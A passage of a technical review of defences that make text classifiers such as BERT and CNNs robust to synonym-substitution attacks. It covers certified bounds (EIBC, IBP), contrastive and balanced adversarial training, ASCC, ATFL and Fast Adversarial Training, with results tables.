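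- **With normal training:** they train the vectors on the EIBC loss alone for 20 passes through the training texts, freeze them, and then train the rest of the network for one pass with ordinary cross-entropy.
- **With IBP training:** they apply both losses at the same time, for half as many passes as IBP training needs alone.

### Why smaller boxes give better proofs

The paper's theorem connects the network's output bounds to its word vectors. Let t be the label with the highest score on the original text and y any other label. A proof of robustness needs the highest possible score for y to be below the lowest possible score for t, so upper(y) − lower(t) must be negative. According to the theorem, the largest per-dimension difference between a word and its synonyms controls an upper limit on this quantity. The argument runs as follows:

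1. Rewrite upper(y) − lower(t) as [upper(y) − score(y)] + [score(t) − lower(t)] − [score(t) − score(y)]. The last bracket is the lead of label t on the original text, which is a constant for a fixed network. Only the first two brackets, the gaps between scores and their bounds, depend on the boxes.
2. Replace each of these gaps with the largest one for any label. This can only increase the total.
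3. Trace the gaps back through the network. An affine layer multiplies them by at most |W|, and an activation function multiplies them by at most its own sensitivity, which is 1 for a ReLU. Together, these factors give a constant C for the whole network.
4. At the word vectors, the gap in each dimension is at most the largest difference between a word and any of its synonyms. Taking the largest such difference over all words in the text gives the theorem.

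In the example, "terrible" scores 4 for negative and 1 for positive, a lead of 3. The gaps between the scores and their bounds are 4s and 2s, or 6s in total. The proof works when 6s is less than 3, so s must again be below 0.5.

The theorem applies to a fixed network, but C depends on the weights, which change during training. If the weights grow as the boxes shrink, C grows too and nothing improves. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the boxes will be small enough for a proof. The theorem limits the largest difference in a text, but the training loss averages over the text's words, so a few words can keep wide boxes.

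In Wang and colleagues' experiments, after EIBC had trained the word vectors, one pass of normal training brought certified accuracy on IMDB close to that of IBP, but further passes lowered it. The vectors were frozen during normal training, so changes to the later layers' weights must have caused the drop. Ordinary cross-entropy does nothing to keep C small, unlike the IBP loss, which includes the output bounds.

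The proof may also help explain why the choice of norm matters. An affine layer adds the half-widths of all coordinates, weighted by |W|, so every dimension contributes to the output gap. The Manhattan norm also depends on every dimension, while the Chebyshev norm depends only on the widest. With IBP training, certified accuracy on IMDB was 84.78% with the Manhattan norm, 81.47% with the Euclidean norm and 60.60% with the Chebyshev norm.

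### Certified accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested EIBC on IMDB, YELP (a different review dataset from Yelp-5) and SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews. They used a CNN with three filter widths. For comparison, they trained the same network with IBP alone and took published results for two defences built on BERT.

| Certified robust accuracy (%) | Network | IMDB | YELP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
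| SAFER | BERT | 69.20 | 80.63 | – |
| CISS | BERT | 75.25 | 90.47 | – |
| IBP training | CNN | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| EIBC with normal training | CNN | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| EIBC with IBP training | CNN | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

Adding EIBC to IBP training raised certified accuracy by 8.1 points on IMDB, 4.9 on YELP and 7.8 on SST-2. The SST-2 figure is the least precise because its test set has only 873 sentences, but the gain is still too large to attribute to chance. On YELP, the share of reviews not certified as correctly classified fell by 44%, from 11.3% to 6.3%.

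SAFER and CISS use randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered versions of a text and derives a guarantee from how often each label is predicted. *Text-CRS* also uses it, and its guarantee covers larger changes when the most common label has a bigger lead. A small CNN trained with EIBC and IBP beat SAFER and CISS, which both use BERT, even though BERT is normally the more accurate classifier.

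Part of the gain on IMDB comes from words that the attacker cannot replace. The synonym lists cover only the words in the counter-fitted vocabulary. Jia and colleagues deleted all other words from the reviews because a network could raise its certified accuracy by relying on them, which they do not consider a valid strategy for robustness in general. Wang and colleagues kept every word that has a GloVe vector, since deleting words could leave some short reviews empty. When they repeated the IMDB test with the smaller vocabulary, IBP scored 76.16% and EIBC with IBP training scored 82.40%, a gain of 6.2 points instead of 8.1.

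EIBC with normal training does less well. It has a higher certified accuracy than IBP on YELP but a lower one on IMDB and SST-2. Under the genetic attack, however, it came out ahead on IMDB:

| IMDB (%) | Certified | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | – | 8.0 |
| IBP training | 76.73 | 74.90 |
| EIBC with normal training | 72.37 | 77.10 |
| EIBC with IBP training | 84.78 | 86.10 |

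In the IBP row, certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same texts. The certified figures cover the whole test set of 25,000 reviews, while the attack figures cover only 1,000 random reviews. With a sample of 1,000, the 2.2-point lead under attack of EIBC with normal training over IBP is within the margin of error. The certified accuracy of EIBC with normal training is 4.4 points lower than IBP's, a reliable difference on 25,000 reviews.

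IBP training optimises the bounds that certification uses, so its better certification results are unsurprising. EIBC with normal training leaves more reviews undecided, meaning that the genetic attack did not flip them but IBP could not prove them safe. Some of them may be safe, and a stronger attack might flip others.

### Synonyms missing from training

Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the defender knows only part of it. For each word with n synonyms, they trained on only γn randomly chosen synonyms (rounded up), then measured certified accuracy against all n. For a word with eight synonyms, training uses one when γ = 0.1 and four when γ = 0.5.

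They varied γ from 0.1 to 0.7 on IMDB and SST-2. As γ fell, the certified accuracy of IBP training dropped quickly, while that of EIBC with normal training stayed fairly stable. EIBC with IBP training performed best of the three in most cases. The researchers conclude that robustness in the word vectors carries over to unseen synonyms better than robustness in the rest of the network.

One likely reason is that moving a word towards one synonym also brings it nearer to that synonym's neighbours. If training pulls "terrible" towards "awful", and "awful" towards "dreadful", then "terrible" and "dreadful" end up closer together, even if neither is on the other's shortened list.

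However, EIBC may still train on many of the "unseen" pairs. If two words are on each other's lists of eight, and each list independently keeps a random four, the pair stays on at least one list 75% of the time, and EIBC still pulls the words together. With γ = 0.1, the pair stays on at least one list only about 23% of the time, so the results for low γ are the more demanding test.

The held-out words also came from the same counter-fitted vectors as the training words. An attacker who took synonyms from WordNet might find pairs that EIBC had never brought closer. The certificate would not cover those pairs, because IBP can prove robustness only to words included in the box.

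### Why the bounds are too loose for BERT

Wang and colleagues did not apply EIBC with IBP training to BERT, because the bounds become too loose in its attention layers. Attention determines how much each word's representation draws on every other word by multiplying a vector computed from one word, the query, by a vector computed from another, the key. Both vectors vary with the input, whereas an affine layer multiplies its input by fixed weights.

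IBP treats the two factors as independent, which can make the range of their product much too wide. Suppose both factors equal x, a number between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is between 0 and 1, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this accumulate over many products and layers. Still, Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of test examples for a small attention model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

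*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives tighter bounds for attention than a 2020 method that bounds each product with a plane. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at most x and also at most y. The 2020 method always uses the same one of these limits, even when the other is tighter. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so x is a very loose limit and y is almost exact. Liu and colleagues use a weighted mix of the two limits and let an optimiser choose the weights for each product. On six-layer transformers, they could certify changes to a word vector up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method could.

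Their tests fall well short of what a defence against substitution needs. They changed only one word at a time, but an attacker may change dozens, and the largest pretrained model they tried was TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT with four layers. They describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Recent work on certifying robustness to word substitution itself, such as that of Bouri and colleagues, covers only CNNs and LSTMs.

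Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that using boxes makes the worst case harder to find. When both the query and a key can vary within boxes, finding it is NP-hard even for one attention head and two words, so probably no efficient method always succeeds. If each word instead has a list of allowed substitutes, the exact worst case for one head is easy to compute. The method tries each candidate for the query word and, with the query fixed, chooses the worst substitute for every other word separately. For ten words with nine options each, this takes roughly 700 query–key scores instead of a search through 3.5 billion sentences.

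This result covers a single attention head, but a transformer has many heads in successive layers. After the first layer, each word's representation depends on the substitutions at other positions, so its possible values no longer form a short list. Ataei's certificate for continuously varying query and key vectors has an error that shrinks with the square of the size of the variation. Smaller boxes around synonyms should therefore make attention easier to certify too, but neither Ataei nor Liu's group trained word vectors for this purpose.

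## Losses on whole sentences, and models that miss real changes of meaning

The tests so far count an error whenever a word swap changes a classifier's prediction. A classifier that never changed its prediction would pass them all but miss edits that reverse a text's meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls the first kind of error "fickle" and the second "obstinate".

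In their example, BERT had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. The first is "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the second asks for the main difference between digital and analog.

| Change to the first question | Correct label | BERT's label (confidence) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | duplicate | duplicate (92.2%) | – |
| "digital" → "digitized" | duplicate | not duplicate (92.3%) | fickle |
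| "difference" → "sameness" | not duplicate | duplicate (97.6%) | obstinate |

Write O(x) for the correct label of a text x, and suppose that the classifier f gets x right. An altered text x′ then produces

- a fickle error if O(x′) = O(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- an obstinate error if O(x′) ≠ O(x) but f(x′) = f(x).

Chen and colleagues argue that resisting synonym swaps conflicts with detecting real changes of meaning because distances between representations do not match differences in meaning. Suppose that a synonym moves a sentence's representation by 5 and an antonym moves it by 3. A model trained to give one answer everywhere within 5 of the original will keep its answer when the synonym is swapped in, but also when the antonym is.

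BERT's representations often have this mismatch. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) took 9,626 sentences from film reviews and made two copies of each, one with a word replaced by a synonym and one with a word replaced by an antonym. BERT represented the synonym copy as more similar to the original in at most 47.0% of cases, whichever layer and similarity measure they used, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

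### Antonym attacks after synonym training

Chen and colleagues tested whether training against fickle errors causes obstinate ones. They used BERT and RoBERTa on two main tasks:

- **QQP:** decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates.
- **MNLI:** decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

They chose pairs of texts because replacing a word in one text with an antonym usually changes its relation to the other. For the same reason, they ran the antonym attack only on duplicate questions and on MNLI pairs whose label was not "neither". The antonym attack could replace only one word, using an antonym from WordNet, while the synonym attack could change any number of words.

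They compared normal training with SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms at every training step, and with A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training. Each cell gives the success rate of the antonym attack, then that of the synonym attack. Lower is better for both.

| Antonym / synonym attack success (%) | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa | QQP, BERT | QQP, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
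| Normal training | 57.5 / 36.6 | 55.9 / 30.9 | 44.9 / 21.2 | 40.5 / 18.9 |
| A2T | 56.5 / 21.7 | 56.8 / 19.8 | 36.3 / 14.7 | 42.4 / 13.0 |
| SAFER | 63.3 / 10.6 | 67.2 / 10.0 | 50.1 / 4.8 | 46.1 / 4.9 |

SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by at least two thirds but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 points. BERT showed the same pattern on two more collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MRPC. Training with smaller batches strengthened both effects, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the synonym-swapped texts.

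A2T did not produce the same trade-off. It made RoBERTa slightly more vulnerable to antonyms but BERT less vulnerable, by almost nine points on QQP. A model can therefore become more robust to synonyms without making more obstinate errors.

SAFER's synonym list may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues describe the synonyms as near neighbours in GloVe. If they used ordinary GloVe vectors instead of counter-fitted ones, some of the "synonyms" were antonyms, and SAFER directly trained the models to ignore the change when a word was replaced by its antonym.

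The antonym success rates probably overstate the number of real errors, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a sentence calls the weather great and proposes going out to have fun. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the sentence odd, but it still implies that the speaker wants outdoor activities, so a model that keeps the same label is correct. The overstatement matters less when comparing models that face the same attack.

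They also tested negation attacks, which add a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", or remove one. As SAFER training made the models more robust to synonyms, negation attacks succeeded more often on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI. SAFER swaps synonyms and does not add or remove negations, so any effect on negation is indirect, which may be why it was less consistent.

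Human edits provide firmer evidence because their correct labels are known. Wang, Ding and colleagues used contrast sets, which are test texts that people have edited slightly so that the correct label changes. They trained models with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors in directions that increase the loss. On IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy on reviews altered by TextFooler from 88.7% to 91.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the contrast set from 89.8% to 87.7%. RoBERTa gained 1.3 points on the altered reviews and lost 0.4 on the contrast set. The trade-off therefore also appears when models classify single texts, though it is small there.

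### Balanced Adversarial Training

Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) adds a loss that treats synonyms and antonyms differently. The anchor is the original text x, the positive x⁺ is a version with synonyms swapped in, and the negative x⁻ is a version with an antonym. Chen and colleagues tried two forms of the loss, each added to the usual classification loss:

pairwise = a × d(x, x⁺) + b × max(0, m − d(x, x⁻)),

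triplet = λ × max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + m).

Here d is a distance between whole-text representations, based on cosine similarity and ranging from 0 to 1, m is the margin, and a, b and λ are weights.

The pairwise form has the same structure as FTML's loss, but BAT applies it to whole texts, so the same word can have different effects in different sentences. BAT also swaps words at random, without checking whether the model's prediction changes, so it doesn't need to search for the most damaging variants.

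Chen and colleagues got the best results with a margin m close to 1. At m = 1, the expressions inside the brackets can never be negative, because no distance exceeds 1. Both losses are then weighted sums of d(x, x⁺) and 1 − d(x, x⁻) and differ only in their weights, so differences between their results are weak evidence about whether triplets work better than pairs.

| Antonym / synonym attack success (%) | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa | QQP, BERT | QQP, RoBERTa |
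|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, pairwise | 35.5 / 26.7 | 38.7 / 27.3 | 22.5 / 16.0 | 15.3 / 16.6 |
| BAT, triplet | 34.3 / 25.7 | 33.0 / 27.5 | 16.2 / 15.7 | 13.0 / 16.9 |

Both forms reduced both kinds of error in every case compared with normal training. The triplet form cut the success rate of antonym attacks by about 40% on MNLI and by about two thirds on QQP. It gave much less protection against synonym attacks, which succeeded more than twice as often as they did against SAFER. For RoBERTa on QQP, BAT lowered the success rate of synonym attacks only from 18.9% to 16.9%.

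In tests with BERT on MNLI, putting more weight on the pull towards synonym versions made antonym attacks more successful, and putting more weight on the push away from antonym versions made synonym attacks slightly more successful.

BAT's results against antonyms may overstate its robustness, because training and testing used the same WordNet antonyms. The test also counts an attack as defeated whenever the model changes its answer, but on MNLI, which has three labels, the new answer can still be wrong. BAT's loss does not specify which label the antonym version should have.

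### Random words or deliberate opposites

BAT uses a version of the sentence with a word replaced by its antonym as the negative whenever it can find one. FTML picks its negatives at random, so they almost never include an antonym of the anchor word. Yang and colleagues tested FTML only against synonym attacks, and no other group appears to have published a test of it on antonyms or negation.

FTML may do better than SAFER on such a test because it changes distances only in the embedding table, and the counter-fitted lists seldom pair a word with its antonym. The vectors for "difference" and "sameness" can therefore stay far apart, so the later layers can still respond when one word replaces the other. The main risk comes from words with several meanings, such as "cheap". The IMDB contrast set would be a convenient test, since Yang's group has already trained FTML models on IMDB.

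An experiment with CLINE, the training method that Wang, Ding and colleagues propose, gives some evidence on how much the choice of negatives matters. CLINE continues RoBERTa's general training on unlabelled text, before any training for a particular task. For each text, it makes a positive by replacing about 40% of the words with synonyms, broader terms or other forms of the same word. It makes a negative by replacing about 20% with antonyms and random words. The contrastive part of its loss is

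loss = −log( s⁺ / (s⁺ + s⁻) ),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the exponentials of the original's dot products with the positive and the negative. If the dot products are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If they are 1 and 2, it is 1.31.

The researchers then replaced the constructed negatives with random text examples. They measured contrast consistency, the share of cases in which a model answers the original and its edited versions correctly. The two tasks were PERSPECTRUM, in which a model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and BoolQ, in which it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

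| Contrast consistency (%) | PERSPECTRUM | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 65.0 | 43.9 |
| CLINE with random negatives | 65.9 | 44.5 |
| CLINE with constructed negatives | 72.2 | 47.8 |

Most of CLINE's gain disappeared when its negatives were random texts. A random text usually has a different topic, so a model can separate it from the original without detecting small changes in meaning. But the experiment compared whole texts, so it does not show how FTML would perform with antonyms in place of random words.

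CLINE gave little protection against synonym attacks. On texts that TextFooler had altered, it was 0.3 to 0.8 points more accurate than RoBERTa across four datasets.

### Contrastive training against live attacks

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, point out that such ready-made texts are an easier test than an attack run against the defended model. Their own method uses an attack during training, much like the whole-text approach that Yang's group rejected as too slow. A fast attack makes it practical:

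1. Use the gradient to find the word with the most influence on the contrastive loss.
2. Ask BERT for likely replacements, and discard those too far from the original word in counter-fitted vectors.
3. Choose the replacement that moves the text's representation furthest in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then use the result as the positive.

The negatives are other texts, and the method needs no labels. After this training, the researchers adapted BERT to each classification task in the usual way.

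| TextFooler success (%) | IMDB | AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| Contrastive training | 87.8 | 80.7 |
| Adversarial training | 75.3 | 25.1 |
| Both | 74.4 | 23.5 |

Contrastive training helped, but far less than adversarial training, and combining the two added only one or two points over adversarial training alone. After contrastive training, BERT was 92.4% accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews, but TextFooler's attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time, which reduced its accuracy to about 11%.

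Distances between representations help explain the weak result. On AG's News, contrastive training reduced the average distance between a text and its attacked version from 2.4 to 1.8, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.7. The distance between different texts hardly changed. Adversarial training uses the labels, so it can target the substitutions that cause wrong answers in the task.

*RobustSentEmbed* (2024) also combines contrastive learning with adversarial changes. On average, five attacks succeeded less often against its sentence representations than against those of two earlier models, SimCSE and USCAL.

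### Image search in Ukrainian

*From Benchmark to Better Embeddings* (Mudryi and Laba, 2025) extends training with synonyms to OpenCLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. Given a Ukrainian caption, the model ranks images by how close they are to it in that space. The measure below is the share of captions for which the correct image ranks first.

The researchers replaced one word per caption with a synonym from a dictionary, from the language model GPT-4o, or from a hybrid method in which GPT-4o chose from the dictionary's suggestions. They then trained OpenCLIP further on Ukrainian captions, with and without extra copies of them in which GPT-4o had replaced one noun.

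| Correct image ranked first (%) | Original model | Trained on Ukrainian captions | With synonym copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered captions | 32.1 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 7.6 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o synonyms | 10.9 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| Hybrid synonyms | 16.8 | 26.7 | 28.1 |

Ordinary Ukrainian captions account for most of the improvement. The synonym copies added between 0.3 and 2.0 points. The gain was largest on GPT-4o's synonyms, which were made the same way as the training copies. The dictionary results exaggerate the model's weakness, since Mudryi and Laba judged only 35% of the dictionary's substitutes correct.

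The share fell less for English captions. With GPT-4o's synonyms, it fell from 41.6% to 30.4%, a relative drop of about a quarter, compared with two thirds in Ukrainian. One cause may be how the model splits rare words. It matched the usual Ukrainian word for "bicycle" to the right part of a picture, but split the rarer synonym "ровер" into two pieces and matched it less well. Yang's group added whole words to BERT to avoid a similar problem, whereas Mudryi and Laba kept OpenCLIP's vocabulary unchanged. They found the same overall pattern in Czech, with smaller drops.

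Their training used the standard contrastive loss, without captions deliberately changed to mean something else, so the model got little direct training in separating a caption from a near-copy in which an antonym replaces a word.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) addresses a different kind of edit in the same family of models. It trains the text encoder to withstand changes to one or two characters, which slightly reduces performance on unaltered captions.

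### Sentence encoders that separate opposites

Stability can be a misleading goal for an encoder. One example is *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026), a sentence-embedding method that trains a small network on top of a frozen BERT. It creates positives by replacing, masking or deleting 70% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a sentence, and uses other sentences in the training batch as negatives.

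When 90% of these words were replaced with WordNet synonyms, the network still matched about 90% of altered sentences to their originals among 3,000 candidates. SimCSE matched 84% and plain BERT 46%. But the researchers acknowledge that deleting or replacing so many words can change a sentence's meaning, and the training rewards the network for ignoring such changes. The matching test would not expose this problem, because the encoder only has to distinguish the original from unrelated sentences, not from one that means the opposite. The researchers did not test whether the added stability helps with any practical task.

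*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an encoder to separate opposites. Each triple has a plain statement as the anchor, a hedged version (for example, with "probably" added) as the positive, and a negated version as the negative. GPT-3.5 wrote the hedged and negated versions, and some of the negatives replace the main predicate with an antonym. Training the encoder MPNet on 248,000 triples lowered the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39.

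The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2, while the average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. Within the general datasets, the document retrieval score fell more, from 43.1 to 35.8. Using more triples tended to improve negation further but reduce general performance.

*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of synonym training from that of deliberate negatives. The researchers trained the same version of MPNet on 3.3 million pairs, each matching a term with a synonym or a definition. One model used only other items in the batch as negatives. Another, otherwise identical, also learned to reject definitions altered by simple rules. The antonym and negation scores below measure how reliably each model gives a correct pair a higher similarity than an altered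 one, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Before training | Synonyms and definitions only | With altered definitions as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.894 | 0.946 | 0.964 |
| Negation | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.984 |
| Correct definition in the top ten | 55.2% | 65.7% | 65.1% |

Training on synonyms and definitions without deliberate negatives made antonyms easier to tell apart, which is encouraging for FTML, but it barely helped with negation. Training with the altered definitions nearly solved the negation test and had little effect on the ranking of definitions. However, the training and test edits were similar in kind, and each model was trained only once.

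FTML in its present form could not use this remedy for negation, because its loss compares one word's vector with another's. A negated sentence differs from the original by a word such as "not", whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Training a classifier to handle negation would require a loss on whole sentences or labelled examples of negation.

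## Defences that change the network instead of the word vectors

A synonym swap changes a classifier's output by at most the distance it moves the input multiplied by the network's sensitivity. FTML and EIBC reduce the distance, while other defences mainly train the rest of the network to react less to a swap. ATFL and ASCC do this with altered inputs built from a synonym list, but Fast Adversarial Training and Growth Bound Matrices don't need a list. Some of the published scores for these other defences are higher than FTML's, but several are no longer higher when the scores are calculated over the same texts.

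### Training on swapped synonyms

Wang and colleagues built ATFL around their fast gradient attack. For every training text, the attack makes one swap at a time until the predicted label changes or it reaches its round limit. ATFL then trains the network on the original and altered texts together.

For a text with 200 replaceable words and eight synonyms for each, an attack that runs the network on every candidate swap would need 1,600 runs to choose one. The gradient attack needs one backward pass, and it was on average 970 times faster than an improved version of the genetic attack. At each position, it considers only synonyms of the original word, so repeated swaps cannot turn "shoddy" into "cheap" and then into "inexpensive".

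The training loss is

½ J(x) + ½ J(x′) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖,

where x′ is the altered text, J is the cross-entropy and F(x) is the list of scores for all labels. The last term, called logit pairing, penalises any difference between the two sets of scores, even when both give the right label.

The logit-pairing term helps some networks much more than others. When Wang and colleagues attacked a CNN on 200 news articles with the improved genetic attack, the network's accuracy was 30.0% without a defence, 75.0% after training on altered texts alone, and 88.0% with logit pairing added. For a bidirectional LSTM, the term added only 1.5 points, too little to be reliable with 200 articles. Two other training losses that work well for images, TRADES and CLP, left the CNN no more robust than ordinary training did.

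ASCC trains on blends of word vectors instead of real substitutes. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replace the vector of a word w with

v̂(w) = Σ cⱼ × v(sⱼ),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are w and its synonyms, and the weights cⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. The possible blends fill the convex hull of the vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

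The hull is usually much smaller than the box that IBP uses. In the earlier example of a failed proof, "terrible" was at (2, 2), "awful" at (1, 3) and "dreadful" at (3, 1). The box around them included the point (1, 1), where the negative score fell to 0. All blends of the three words lie on the line between "awful" and "dreadful", where a + b is always 4. The negative score there is 4 and the positive score is at most 3, so the network classifies every blend correctly. ASCC searches for a damaging blend with ten gradient steps and trains the network on the result, but it does not prove that the network is correct for every blend.

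A blend may not resemble any actual word, so Dong's group add a penalty on its entropy, −Σ cⱼ log cⱼ. The entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and 0.69 when two words share it equally. The search looks for the blend that maximises

4 × KL − 10 × (average entropy of the words' weights),

where KL measures how far the predicted probabilities for the blended text differ from those for the original. Training then minimises the cross-entropy on the original text plus the KL term. On IMDB, the entropy penalty raised a CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

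ASCC also changes the word vectors, because each blend is a weighted sum of them and the gradient reaches every synonym with a non-zero weight. Dong and colleagues froze the resulting vectors in an LSTM and trained its other layers normally. The LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with frozen ordinary GloVe vectors. An LSTM trained entirely with ASCC scored 79.0%. Most of ASCC's protection therefore seems to come from the vectors, and the rest from the later layers. In the same kind of test, FTML's vectors alone gave full protection.

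### When the attacker uses another list

ATFL, ASCC and FTML all train on a list of synonyms, but an attacker can choose substitutes from any source. *Searching for an Effective Defender* measures how much this matters by comparing eleven defences on BERT. Attackers use counter-fitted synonyms, while defenders use ordinary GloVe neighbours.

For three defences, the researchers repeated the tests with the attacker's list available during training. The table gives accuracy on AG's News, a collection of news articles in four categories. The TextBugger attack mixes word swaps with changes to individual characters.

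| Accuracy under attack (%) | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextFooler, different list | TextBugger, attacker's list | TextBugger, different list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

DNE, like ASCC, trains on blends of synonyms' vectors. Without a defence, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1%. ASCC raised it by 19.9 points when it used the attacker's synonym list, but by only 9.1 points when it used a different one. The gains from SAFER and DNE also fell by more than half when they used a different list.

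The two lists partly overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' list included 73% of the defenders' synonyms. However, the defenders' list was probably also worse, because ordinary GloVe vectors place many antonyms close together. A defender with a good list from another source might lose less.

FTML came out after this benchmark. It would probably lose some accuracy against an unfamiliar synonym list too. However, EIBC's results with hidden synonyms suggest that trained vectors give some protection against unlisted words. The size of FTML's loss is the most important unknown about its practical value.

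The benchmark also shows that defences can look stronger than they are. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged its scores for the randomly altered copies of a text, but 78.6% when it counted the copies' votes. Nearly all the copies tend to vote the same way, so a single swap rarely changes the count, and an attacker who relies on scores cannot tell which swaps are useful. The researchers recommend averaging the scores in future comparisons.

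*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) points out that overconfident networks can cause the same problem. If a network assigns almost 100% probability to one label whatever the text, its scores barely move during an attack until the label changes. Label-only attacks such as HLA can help detect this. FTML kept its accuracy under HLA, so hidden scores are unlikely to explain its results.

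### Fast Adversarial Training

A defender who does not know the attacker's synonyms can train the network to resist shifts in the word vectors in any harmful direction. FreeLB++, the benchmark's strongest method against TextFooler, does this by adding noise to them in several gradient steps. The original FreeLB kept the noise very small. FreeLB++ removes that limit and takes more steps, which raised BERT's accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler from 31.6% to 51.5%.

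Several gradient steps for every training text take a long time. In 2025, Yang and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on FTML, introduced Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), which takes only one. If δ′ is the noise for the same text in the previous pass through the data, FAT computes the new noise in two stages:

- **Start:** give each coordinate the same sign as in δ′ and a small random size.
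- **Step:** add ε × ∇L / ‖∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient of the classification loss at the starting point and ε = 0.2.

The network then trains on the text's word vectors plus this noise. In the toy classifier from the first section, "terrible" was at (1, 1) and the score rose fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.2 in that direction moves the vector to (1.12, 1.16) and raises the score from −2.0 to −1.8. Training pushes the score for the shifted vector back down.

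Ignoring the small random start, the loss at the shifted point is approximately

L(v) + ε × ‖∇L(v)‖.

Training on one step of noise is therefore similar to adding a penalty on the length of the gradient, which makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the input. The noise is too small to match most word swaps. As the formula is written, it can shift all of a text's word vectors by a combined distance of at most 0.25, while words in BERT's table start 1.48 apart on average. Synonyms may be closer than that, but FAT's protection probably comes from a smoother network rather than from covering the substitutes.

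Two measurements on 1,000 IMDB reviews support the method's shortcuts. The signs of the noise from one gradient step generally matched those from several steps in over 90% of coordinates. From one pass through the data to the next, the signs matched in 77% to 97% of coordinates. The signs of unrelated noise would match in about half.

Computing the noise in T steps takes T backward passes, and updating the network takes one more. Going through the data ten times with five-step noise therefore takes 10 × 6 = 60 backward passes per text. FAT needs only two backward passes per text each time, so it can go through the data 30 times with the same total.

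The researchers attacked 800 random texts from each of four datasets. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the DBpedia task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

| BERT's accuracy under TextFooler (%) | IMDB | AG's News | QNLI | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| Best rival without a synonym list | 40.5 | 42.4 | 32.3 | 66.5 |
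| FAT, 10 passes | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 | – |
| FAT, 30 passes | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 | 92.0 |

After ten passes, FAT was no better than the best rivals. Most of its lead therefore comes from longer training, which is practical because FAT is fast. When the multi-step method also trained for 30 passes on IMDB, it came close to FAT but took about three times as long. Reusing the previous direction matters less. It raised accuracy on IMDB from 67.3% to 70.8%, but 800 texts are too few to confirm that difference, though results under TextFooler improved on all four datasets.

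Short training may also explain why similar methods have done badly elsewhere. Wang and Lin trained BERT with multi-step noise on SST-2 for four passes through the data. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 8.7%, compared with 6.6% without a defence. They suggest that noise in the vectors may not represent the texts that attackers can write. FAT's results show that such noise can help if training is long enough. But very long training can also make a network overconfident, which may hinder TextFooler because the attack relies on the network's scores. A control with 30 passes of ordinary training would help separate these effects.

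FAT's lead on BERT may also be overstated because many of the rival scores, including all the IMDB ones, come from an earlier paper and not from new runs. The researchers ran every method themselves for RoBERTa on IMDB. FAT scored 74.4% there under TextFooler, and the best rival, another noise-based method called TAVAT, scored 66.8%. That lead is 7.6 points, compared with 30.3 on BERT.

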